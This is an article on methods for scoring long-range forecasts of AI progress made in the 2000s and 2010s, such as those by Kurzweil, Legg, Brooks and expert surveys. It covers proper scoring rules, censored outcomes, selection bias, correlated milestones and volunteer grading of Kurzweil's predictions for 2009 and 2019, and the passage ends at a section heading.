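# Scoring Long-Range AI Forecasts of the 2000s and 2010s Before Their Horizons Arrive

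## Which forecasts are at issue and what can be checked so far

Between 1999 and 2018, inventors, computer scientists and the respondents to several expert surveys forecast when advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would happen. Many of them cared most about the arrival of a machine with roughly the full mental range of a person, which they expected in years such as 2029, 2040 or 2061. Those years are still ahead in December 2026, but the same people often predicted earlier milestones as well, and some of those dates have passed.

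In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech and text recognition, described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The book slightly predates the 2000s, but it belongs with the forecasts of that decade and the next because of its deadlines in 2009, 2019 and 2029. His best-known date is 2029. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, quote him calling it a "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by that year, which means that human judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. That claim is still open, but his claims about 2009 and 2019 can be checked because both years are over. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, a set of book reviews, reproduces twelve of his predictions for 2009, including that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations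 per second, that people would produce most text by speaking to a computer, and that telephones that translate speech would be in common use. The book is therefore a partially resolved forecast, meaning that some of its claims can already be checked while its main date lies ahead.

Waiting for the end date is a poor option because governments, companies and researchers are making plans based on these forecasts now, and a verdict in 2040 or 2061 will come too late to help them choose whom to listen to. The end date also yields little evidence. A pass or fail on the Turing test in 2029 is one outcome, which a coin toss would call correctly half the time, whereas Kurzweil counted 108 predictions of his own for 2009 alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. For people who gave probabilities, the end date may settle nothing, since a 50% chance of human-level AI by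 2040 is consistent with either outcome.

We need to decide how to score a forecast that is still unfinished, and whether a good score on the finished part is a reason to believe the same forecaster about the rest. Credentials do not settle the second question. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published dates for the arrival of AI, going back to the 1950s, and could not tell the experts' dates from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They also found that people most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which for a forecast made between 2009 and 2016 means a date between 2024 and 2041.

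### The forms the forecasts take

The simplest form of forecast is a single date, such as Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test. It is easy to check once the year comes, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was.

In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks (2018), a roboticist and a founder of several robot companies, listed predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Many of them give a date before which an event will not happen, and only an early arrival can prove such a claim wrong. For example, Brooks predicted that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, which will be correct even if nobody ever builds one. For some events he also gave a latest date, so those predictions can also fail if the event comes late. He predicted that dexterous robot hands will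 become generally available no earlier than 2030 and no later than 2040.

Surveys usually ask for probabilities, either by naming a probability and asking for the year or by naming a year and asking for the probability. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey that used the first method in 2012 and 2013 with four groups of experts, of whom 170 replied. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used each method with half of its sample of machine learning researchers, and the two halves gave different answers. The median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said 40 years from then, while the median respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. Anyone scoring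 the experts' forecasts therefore has to choose between two sets of numbers, and the choice affects how accurate the experts appear.

A forecast in the form of a trend curve can be checked in any year it covers. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that computer speed per unit of cost was doubling every year, having doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950. If yearly doubling continued for a decade, a dollar would buy 1,024 times as much computing. Observers can compare that with measured prices without waiting for human-level AI. In its 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years, which means computing per dollar had doubled roughly every 2.3 years.

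Some forecasts are conditional. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that HLMI exists. The median answer was 75%, which nobody can test until HLMI exists. Many forecasts that simply give a date also depend on milder conditions, since Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

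Forecasts that describe an event vaguely are the hardest to score. Armstrong and Sotala mention the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader has to study the paper to work out what would count as one. Kurzweil's list for 2009 similarly says that the neo-Luddite movement is growing, but he didn't specify how to measure the movement or how much it would grow.

### The main forecasts

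In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2020, and a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, to occur around 2045. He also expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human breadth. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that respondents disagreed strongly about when AI would reach various milestones, and even about whether it would first pass the Turing test, solve problems like a third-grade pupil or do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median estimates for passing the Turing test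 were 2020 at 10% probability, 2040 at 50% and 2075 at 90%.

In December 2009 Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, noted that Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Asked in 2011 for the years by which he gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, Legg said 2018, 2028 and 2050. If the earlier interval leaves 5% at each end, it implies a 95% chance by 2036, whereas the 2011 answer gives only 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011 he nevertheless described his forecast as unchanged, and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives even odds for 2028, now for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

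| Forecast | Made | Main claims | Last date given | Come due by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 1999 | Computing and daily life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 | 2099 | Claims for 2009 and 2019 |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 2005 | Brain-scale computing for $1,000 about 2020; Turing test by the end of the 2020s; singularity about 2045 | About 2045 | The hardware claim for about 2020 |
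| AGI-09 survey, Baum and colleagues | 2009 | Turing test: 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | 2075 | The 10% date |
| Legg | 2009–2011 | Human-level AI: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050; proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | 2050 | The 10% date and the proto-AGI date |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | HLMI: 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | 2075 | The 10% date |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | HLMI: 50% in 40 years, or 30% within 40 years; chances for single tasks and jobs | 2116 (90% for HLMI) | The ten-year chances, including 1% for HLMI |
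| Brooks | 2018 | Earliest and latest dates for robots, AI, cars and spaceflight | 2050 | Dates up to 2026 |

The year 2061 also comes from the 2016 survey, as the year when the survey team's combined curve, built from both kinds of question, reaches 50%. The plain median of 40 years gives 2056 or 2057.

More of the forecasts have come due in some rows than in others. Kurzweil and Brooks made many separate claims with near dates, and almost all of Brooks's have now been scored. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) ruled in July 2026 on seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028, some of them well before their dates, because he judged that nothing could now happen fast enough to change the result. By his count 19 remain, none dated before 2030, and five of those say "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. In the surveys of human-level AI, the dates that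 have passed are mostly early ones that respondents thought unlikely. If respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by a certain year, its absence that year counts little against their forecast.

The rows also describe different machines. For Müller and Bostrom, a machine counted as HLMI if it could match or beat a typical person in most professions. AI Impacts used a much more demanding definition, under which unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet the first definition years before the second, so 2040 in one survey and 2057 in the other do not amount to a 17-year disagreement about a single event. A median also gives little information about any one respondent's forecast. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, even excluding the seven people who answered "never".

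### What it takes to score a forecast

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to resolve it, which means deciding under stated rules whether the event happened. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules, given in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), provide for a committee that will work out the detailed procedure and settle the bet. In 2009, Baum and colleagues specified the test less fully. When some of their respondents asked which Turing test they meant, the researchers steered them by word of mouth towards an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. Anyone who now wants to resolve "Turing test by 2020" has to know about this guidance, and still cannot be sure that all 21 respondents had the same test in mind.

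Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how it is worded. In the timeline of his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used for many language pairs" by 2009. A reviewer writing in 1999, in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, told readers that the device would be perfected within ten years and would speak Japanese in the caller's own voice. Someone could fairly accept the first version and reject the second. Judges also differ over the same book. Kurzweil marked 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, while Fourmilab's reviewer, writing in 2011, thought that only one of the twelve on the timeline was arguably on its way. Armstrong and Sotala advise scorers to restate a loose prediction in its most reasonable checkable form, and warn them against quietly strengthening a claim they dislike or weakening one they favour.

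Once the outcomes are in, the most common measure is the Brier score. The scorer takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above 0, and higher is better. Here are both scores for three invented forecasts.

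| Invented forecast | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats the champion at a new board game | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |
| A hospital lets a robot operate alone | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | ln 0.7 = −0.36 |
| Software writes most of a daily newspaper | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |
| Average | | | 0.153 | −0.46 |

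Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time gets a squared gap of 0.25 on each forecast, because (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if the event happens and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it does not. A forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would therefore have done better to say 50% throughout. The log score for a 50% forecast is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier score by stating a probability they don't believe. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected squared gap is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The log score also rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes a wrong forecast made with certainty far more heavily. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 0% chance that machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job within ten years. If machines had been able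 to do so by 2026, that answer would have received the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts could offset.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A scorer needs many resolved forecasts at similar probabilities to measure calibration. Three are not enough, and a single forecast, such as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, cannot be well or badly calibrated.

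A score also has to be compared with a baseline forecast, which is a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend continues", that anyone could apply without special knowledge. Always saying 50% is one such rule, but it is a weak baseline for bold technological claims. If a forecaster lists ten striking inventions and only one arrives, a sceptic who gave every item 0% gets a Brier score of 0.1. A forecaster who scores 0.2 on the same list has beaten the 50% rule, which scores 0.25, but has done worse than the sceptic.

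## How to score the part of a forecast that has come due

If an event has a deadline in 2040 and has not happened yet, a scorer knows only that it will happen after December 2026, if it happens at all. Statisticians call this a censored outcome. Medical researchers often face such outcomes because a study usually ends while some of its patients are still alive. Nobody knows how long those patients will live, but they all survived until the study ended. A forecast that gave them little chance of surviving that long deserves a worse score than one that gave them a good chance.

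In a survival study, a patient may leave because of failing health, so researchers have to estimate how leaving relates to survival. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that a scorer who fixes the cut-off date by design needs no such estimate. Anyone scoring AI forecasts can do this. The advantage disappears if people decide to grade old forecasts because a famous milestone has just been reached, since the cut-off then depends on the progress they want to measure.

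### Two scores that can use "not yet"

Write F(t) for the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening by time t, and f(t) for the density, which is the probability per year around time t. The censored log score is:

- log f(t), if the event came at time t
- log(1 − F(now)), if it has not come

To score a forecast from the start of 2013 at the end of 2026, the scorer lists every outcome they could have observed by then: the event came in 2013, in 2014, and so on up to 2026, or it has not come. The forecaster gave each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that turned out to be true. Any probability the forecaster gave to years after 2026 counts toward the single outcome "has not come". The forecasting website Metaculus uses the same idea for numbers beyond a question's range. Its *Scores FAQ*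 explains that the total probability a forecaster gave to those numbers can be scored as a yes/no question.

The Brier score extends to dates if the scorer asks at the end of each elapsed year whether the event has happened by then, takes the squared gap each time, and averages. With ever shorter steps, the sum becomes an integral known as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), here cut off at the present:

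- ∫ F(s)² ds from the forecast date to now, if the event has not come
- ∫ F(s)² ds from the forecast date to t, plus ∫ (1 − F(s))² ds from t to now, if it came at time t

Dividing by the number of elapsed years gives the average Brier score.

The CRPS also works for people who named a single date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. If someone named the end of 2020 and the event has not come by the end of 2026, the cut-off version is 6, the number of years the event is overdue. If someone named the end of 2040 and the event came at the end of 2021, the score is 5 at the end of 2026 and will grow to 19 by the end of 2040. If no machine has passed the Turing test yet, Kurzweil's date of 2029 has a perfect score of 0 so far, but so does any other future date, such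 as 2099. The log score is no use for single dates, because the forecaster gave every other date a probability of zero and any miss scores minus infinity.

### How little an absence tells us

For example, the median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 2022 for a 10% probability, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. We can treat these as one person's forecast from the start of 2013, take each date as the end of the year, and join the points with straight lines. Between 2022 and 2040 the probability rises by 40 percentage points in 18 years, or about 2.2 points a year, so it reaches about 19% by the end of 2026. Assuming a constant yearly risk between the same two points, instead of a straight line, gives a similar figure of 21%.

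People disagree about whether HLMI exists, so suppose for the sake of the example that it does not. Compare the survey forecast with two invented rivals, a cautious one who gave 5% by the end of 2026 and a bold one who gave 50%. The likelihood ratio tells us how many times more probable one forecaster made the observed outcome than another did:

- cautious against survey: 0.95 / 0.81 = 1.17
- cautious against bold: 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

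A ratio of 1.17 is very weak evidence. Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand would now favour the cautious one by 54% to 46%. The maximum ratio against the survey forecast is currently 1 / 0.81, or 1.23, for a rival who had ruled out HLMI completely. If HLMI is still absent at the end of 2040, that maximum will be 2, and if it is still absent at the end of 2075, 10.

An arrival would separate the forecasters much more than an absence. If HLMI had arrived by the end of 2026, the ratio would be 0.19 / 0.05, or 3.8, in favour of the survey forecast over the cautious rival, and 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, in favour of the bold rival over the cautious one. It would take more than eight independent absences, each with a ratio of 1.17, to offset one arrival with a ratio of 3.8.

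The date an event happens adds information. Suppose both rivals spread their probability evenly over the 14 years from 2013 to 2026, while the survey forecast assigns 1% to each year up to 2022. The table gives both scores for an event that has not happened and for one that happened in 2020.

| Forecaster | Chance by end of 2026 | Log score, not yet | Log score, came in 2020 | Average yearly Brier, not yet | Average yearly Brier, came in 2020 |
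|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | −0.05 | −5.63 | 0.001 | 0.46 |
| Survey | 19% | −0.21 | −4.61 | 0.010 | 0.38 |
| Bold | 50% | −0.69 | −3.33 | 0.092 | 0.20 |

The log scores of the cautious forecaster and the survey differ by 0.16 if the event has not happened, and by 1.03 if it happened in 2020.

The two scores can also rank forecasters differently. If the event had come during 2026, the bold forecaster would have the best log score (−3.33, against −3.81 for the survey and −5.63 for the cautious rival) but the worst average Brier score (0.092, against 0.054 and 0.065). The log score depends only on the probability given to the year the event came. The Brier average also counts the 13 earlier years, when the bold forecaster kept raising the probability of something that had not happened. As more years pass after the event, the Brier average will shift in the bold forecaster's favour.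 Both scores are therefore worth computing, and a ranking that depends on which one is used should be treated with caution.

### Scores that a dishonest forecast can win

Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something they don't believe, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. The Brier and log scores are proper, but some rules that look reasonable are not. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, a course for weather forecasters, gives the example of a score equal to the absolute difference between probability and outcome. If an event has a true chance of 40%, a forecaster who says 40% can expect a difference of 0.48, while one who says 0% can expect a smaller difference, 0.40, and so a better score.

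Scoring only the events that have happened rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance that an event comes early. If a scorer uses log f(t) for events that have happened and ignores the rest until they do, someone who believes the survey curve could multiply all their probabilities up to 2026 by 5.3, so that they add up to 100%. They would gain 1.67 in log score whenever the event happened by then and lose nothing when it didn't. Under the censored log score, the same exaggeration leaves no probability for "not yet", so they would receive an infinite penalty if the event still hasn't happened.

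Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that when people are scored only after an event has occurred, those who care more about rewards now than later do best by overstating the chance that it will happen early. They also find strong evidence of such overstatement in data from forecasting tournaments, so forecasters seem to respond to the incentive. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of early dates in forecasts from tournaments that score this way.

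Statisticians have made related mistakes with survival data. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that the censored log score is proper, provided that the cut-off is unrelated to the event's date once the known characteristics of each case are taken into account. They also showed that several popular alternatives are not proper. One of these, the survival-CRPS, differs from the cut-off CRPS above only when the event has come, in which case the second integral runs to infinity instead of stopping at the present. A forecaster whose event came in 2020 is then penalized for all the later decades in which they still had some doubt, while a forecaster whose event has not come is penalized only up to now. Forecasters can exploit this by claiming that the event is certain to come by the cut-off. In one of the paper's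 examples, the true distribution had a survival-CRPS of 3.884 and a deliberately false one had 1.646, where lower is better. The censored log score ranked the true distribution first.

Rindt and colleagues found a similar problem with time-dependent concordance, which measures how often a forecast puts pairs of events in the right order. In their example, a false distribution scored 0.749 and the true one scored 0.541, where higher is better. A judge who checks only whether AI milestones came in the predicted order is using a similar measure, and getting the order right is little evidence that the probabilities were right.

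Stopping both integrals at the present fixes the CRPS. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows how to give some parts of the range more weight than others while keeping the score proper. Giving every date up to now a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of 0 produces the cut-off version. Jonkers and colleagues reach the same formula by first cutting off the forecast at the present, where our observations of the event also end, and then applying an ordinary proper score to the result.

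Jonkers and colleagues also tested scores that fill in missing outcomes using probabilities from the forecast being scored. In one of their simulations, three of the five such scores ranked the true forecast last of five forecasts. Someone scoring AI forecasts in 2026 should therefore never use a forecaster's own expectations for the 2030s to judge the forecaster's performance so far.

No proper score can evaluate the part of a forecast that falls after the cut-off. Two people whose forecasts match for every year up to 2026 get identical scores, even if one expects HLMI in 2030 and the other in 2300. Jonkers and colleagues compare this to a medical study that follows patients for two years, where estimating the five-year risk requires extrapolation.

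### Two selection effects

The absence of a single predicted event is weak evidence, so scorers use lists of milestones. Their choice of milestones can bias the result even if the scoring rule is proper.

Any milestone that forecasters dated to the 2030s or later and that has already happened came early. Grading only these milestones makes the forecasters look too slow, because it leaves out those that could still arrive on time or late. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this bias with 100,000 simulated events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Before the last deadline had passed, the sample contained every event that had already happened, but it contained events that had not happened only if their deadlines were over. Events in the sample therefore happened more often than the perfect forecaster had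 predicted.

Lehmann also describes 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the forecast had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. People who look only at the earthquakes that have happened will conclude that the forecasts were too low, because they leave out the places with no large earthquake so far, whose forecasts run until 2038. The bias appears even when few events are affected. Among 2,018 resolved yes/no events on Metaculus, Lehmann found 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed. Including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points.

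The same error can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) compared two ways of predicting when customers would leave a music streaming service. One method dropped customers as soon as the available records on them ended. This left too many departures in its data, so it overestimated how many people would leave. It still scored better than the other, sounder method at the longest time spans, and Kvamme and Borgan attributed this to scoring that in effect also dropped the customers whose outcome was unknown.

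Grading only deadlines that have passed produces the opposite impression. A list made in December 2026 can include forecasts for 2010 or 2019 but not for 2040. The scorer therefore records a miss when a predicted date passes without the event, but leaves out a forecast of 2040 for something that happened in 2021. As a result, someone whose dates are as often ten years too late as ten years too early will seem to err mostly by predicting events too early.

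Restricting the list to claims whose deadlines have passed is also Lehmann's remedy for the bias towards early arrivals. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, likewise advise people who test AI systems on past events to use only questions whose every possible answer could have been verified by now. Otherwise a question's inclusion reveals its answer. If a visitor from 2035 already knows whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) follows this rule for its questions from forecasting websites, keeping only those that both resolved and were originally due between May and August 2024. The remedy works for stated probabilities, since a well-calibrated forecaster remains well calibrated on the claims with near deadlines.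 But it discards all the evidence from long-range claims, and it does not help with forecasters who gave only dates.

A better method is to score every milestone at one common date, whether or not it has happened or its deadline has passed. For each of the eight invented milestones below, the forecaster gave a year by which it had an even chance of happening and the probability that it would happen by the end of 2026.

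| Milestone | Year for 50% | Chance by end of 2026 | What happened | Squared gap at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 90% | Came in 2015 | 0.01 |
| B | 2018 | 80% | Came in 2017 | 0.04 |
| C | 2020 | 70% | Came in 2024 | 0.09 |
| D | 2022 | 60% | Not yet | 0.36 |
| E | 2035 | 40% | Came in 2021 | 0.36 |
| F | 2040 | 30% | Not yet | 0.09 |
| G | 2045 | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| H | 2050 | 10% | Not yet | 0.01 |

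If we grade only the distant milestones that have arrived, only E counts. It came 14 years early, so the forecaster looks far too slow. If we grade only the milestones whose deadlines have passed, we get A to D. Two of them missed their year, both by being late, so the forecaster looks too hasty. If we grade all eight milestones at the end of 2026, the stated chances add up to 4.0 and four milestones have arrived, so the forecaster was neither too hasty nor too slow. The average Brier score is 0.125.

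This method needs a probability for the common date, which forecasters often didn't give. Lehmann recommends asking forecasters for probabilities across time, so that a scorer can read off the forecast for any date. For older forecasts, the scorer has to estimate the missing probabilities, for example by assuming a constant yearly risk. It is best to choose that assumption before looking at the outcomes.

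Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research group Rethink Priorities, tried both approaches on real AI questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions that asked when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the Metaculus community expected and five of those much earlier. Taken alone, these seven seem to be strong evidence that the community expected events too late. Dillon then considered all 41 questions, including the unresolved ones. The community had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of writing. Its probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of those 11 would have resolved, and four had. Counted this way, the data suggest that the community expected events slightly too early, although Dillon notes that the sample is small and that one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have counted as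 a yes.

### Milestones that fall together

Eight milestones, or 41, may provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one technical advance can settle many of them at once. A language model that can write a passing school essay can probably also translate, summarize and answer customers' questions, so a forecaster who listed these as separate milestones made something close to a single prediction.

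Suppose that one person gave ten language milestones a 60% chance each, another gave them 30%, and all ten came. If the milestones were independent, each would favour the first person by a factor of 2, and together they would do so by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a single advance settled all ten, the factor is 2. The truth usually lies somewhere between, and there is a simple formula for it if every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ:

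effective number of milestones = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten milestones with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more milestones with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 2. The correlation doesn't change the average score, but it should make us much less confident that the score reflects skill.

In Dillon's results, the median forecasts on 41 yes/no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date implied about 17.5 positive outcomes, but only 11 occurred. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dillon still treats this as weak evidence, because an acceleration or slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions together. The questions were also short-range, with a median length of 77 days, so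 a few quiet months could account for much of the shortfall.

Correlation also makes it risky to trust the forecaster with the best score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. The best honest strategy is to average over both possible winners of the presidential election. Someone who wants to finish first should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain, which gives them an excellent score about half the time. The paper quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who described choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. The same thing can happen among people forecasting AI, even if none of them plan it. If some people in 2012 expected language software to improve quickly and others expected it to stall, one of those groups would have a very good record on a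 long list of milestones, whether through insight or luck.

Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that no single event determines the whole score. Few AI forecasters from the 2000s and 2010s left enough dated claims for that. A cruder alternative is to group the milestones by the advance that would settle them, average the scores within each group, and count each group once. The grouping involves judgement, so the scorer should publish it with the result.

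### The same questions and a fair baseline

Scores for different people are directly comparable only if they answered the same questions, as Gneiting and Raftery emphasize. Some places have more predictable weather than others, so a forecaster in an easy location can get a better score than a more skilful one elsewhere. AI questions also vary in predictability. Even a forecaster who knows the true chances can expect a Brier score of 0.25 for a coin toss, but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. People who mostly make claims about very unlikely events will have low Brier scores whether or not they know much about AI.

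Mixing easy and hard questions also distorts the average Brier score, where lower is better. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every 5% question perfectly but answers 50% to all the others, and averages 0.125. Another answers 5% to every 5% question but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, even though many people would care more about foreseeing the rare events. The log score gives more credit for foreseeing them, which is another reason to report it alongside the Brier score.

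When two forecasters covered different ground, the scorer can compare them on the questions they share, or compare each with a baseline on their own questions. Weather services do the latter with a skill score:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, and one who only matches the baseline gets 0. In the invented set of eight milestones, the forecaster's Brier score of 0.125 gives a skill score of 0.5 against the 50% rule. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this form are generally not proper, which means a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. With the Brier score, the gain from doing this becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but correlated AI milestones may provide few independent forecasts.

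The choice of baseline matters most when the forecast events have not happened. A list of only milestones that haven't arrived will always favour the sceptic who said "never". The list must also include milestones that did arrive, and its compilers must have chosen them all before anyone knew which would. In the invented set, four of the eight milestones arrived, so "never" gets a Brier score of 0.5 and a log score of minus infinity. Weather forecasters have a stronger baseline in historical records, such as past temperatures in Seattle on 4 July. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of earlier milestones that arrived within a given number of years.

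## Books graded claim by claim: Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Kurzweil gave no probabilities for the claims in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so nobody can calculate a Brier or log score for them without inventing some. Graders have instead split the book into separate statements, had several people rate each one on a scale from true to false, and averaged the ratings. Stuart Armstrong, who had collected the 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive with Kaj Sotala, did this for the claims about 2009 and later for those about 2019.

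### Two rounds of volunteers

Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for help on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), each received the numbers 1 to 172 in a different random order and worked down the list, so they couldn't pick the claims they had strong opinions about. One person marked all 172 and another marked only ten. The nine gave 531 marks, or about three per claim.

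Volunteers rated claims on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a claim passed if it was true in the United States by 2011. Volunteers had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word such as "routinely", and they were not to give vague claims the benefit of the doubt. Claims lost nothing for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

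Malo Bourgon ran a parallel exercise on Youtopia, a website where volunteers collected points for doing good. They chose which claims to grade, and most claims got only one grade. They also did not receive the instruction to judge each claim separately, so a failed claim may have lowered the grades of the claims next to it.

Armstrong's second exercise, in 2020, was much larger. It covered 105 claims about 2019. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned marks, and 24 of those marked every claim. The 34 volunteers gave 3,078 marks in total, or about 29 per claim. This time a claim had to be true in 2019, with no extra years allowed, and Armstrong asked the volunteers to ignore the effects of the pandemic that had just begun.

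| Mark | Claims for 2009, nine volunteers | Claims for 2019, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Of the marks given to the claims for 2009, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports that the Youtopia group was harsher, with 30% of its marks true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong had earlier marked ten claims chosen at random and found five true to some extent and four false.

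For 2019, the share of true and weakly true marks fell to 24%. The lack of extra years may explain a little of the fall, but most of the failed claims were not near misses. Five claims got the same mark from every volunteer who marked them, and in each case it was "false". These claims included phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images into the eye, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch over the whole body.

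On other claims the volunteers disagreed more. If we number the marks from 1 to 5, a standard deviation of 0 means that everyone gave the same mark, and 2 means that half said "true" and half said "false". The average for the 105 claims was 0.97. The most disputed claim, at 1.7, was that computing is everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer is rarely a problem. Two people who agreed on every fact about students and computers in 2019 could still give this claim opposite marks if they understood "everywhere" and "rarely" differently. Such differences largely average out over 29 marks per claim, but they may not over the three marks per claim for 2009, so the 2009 figures are less reliable.

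### Why Kurzweil counts 86% and the volunteers 42%

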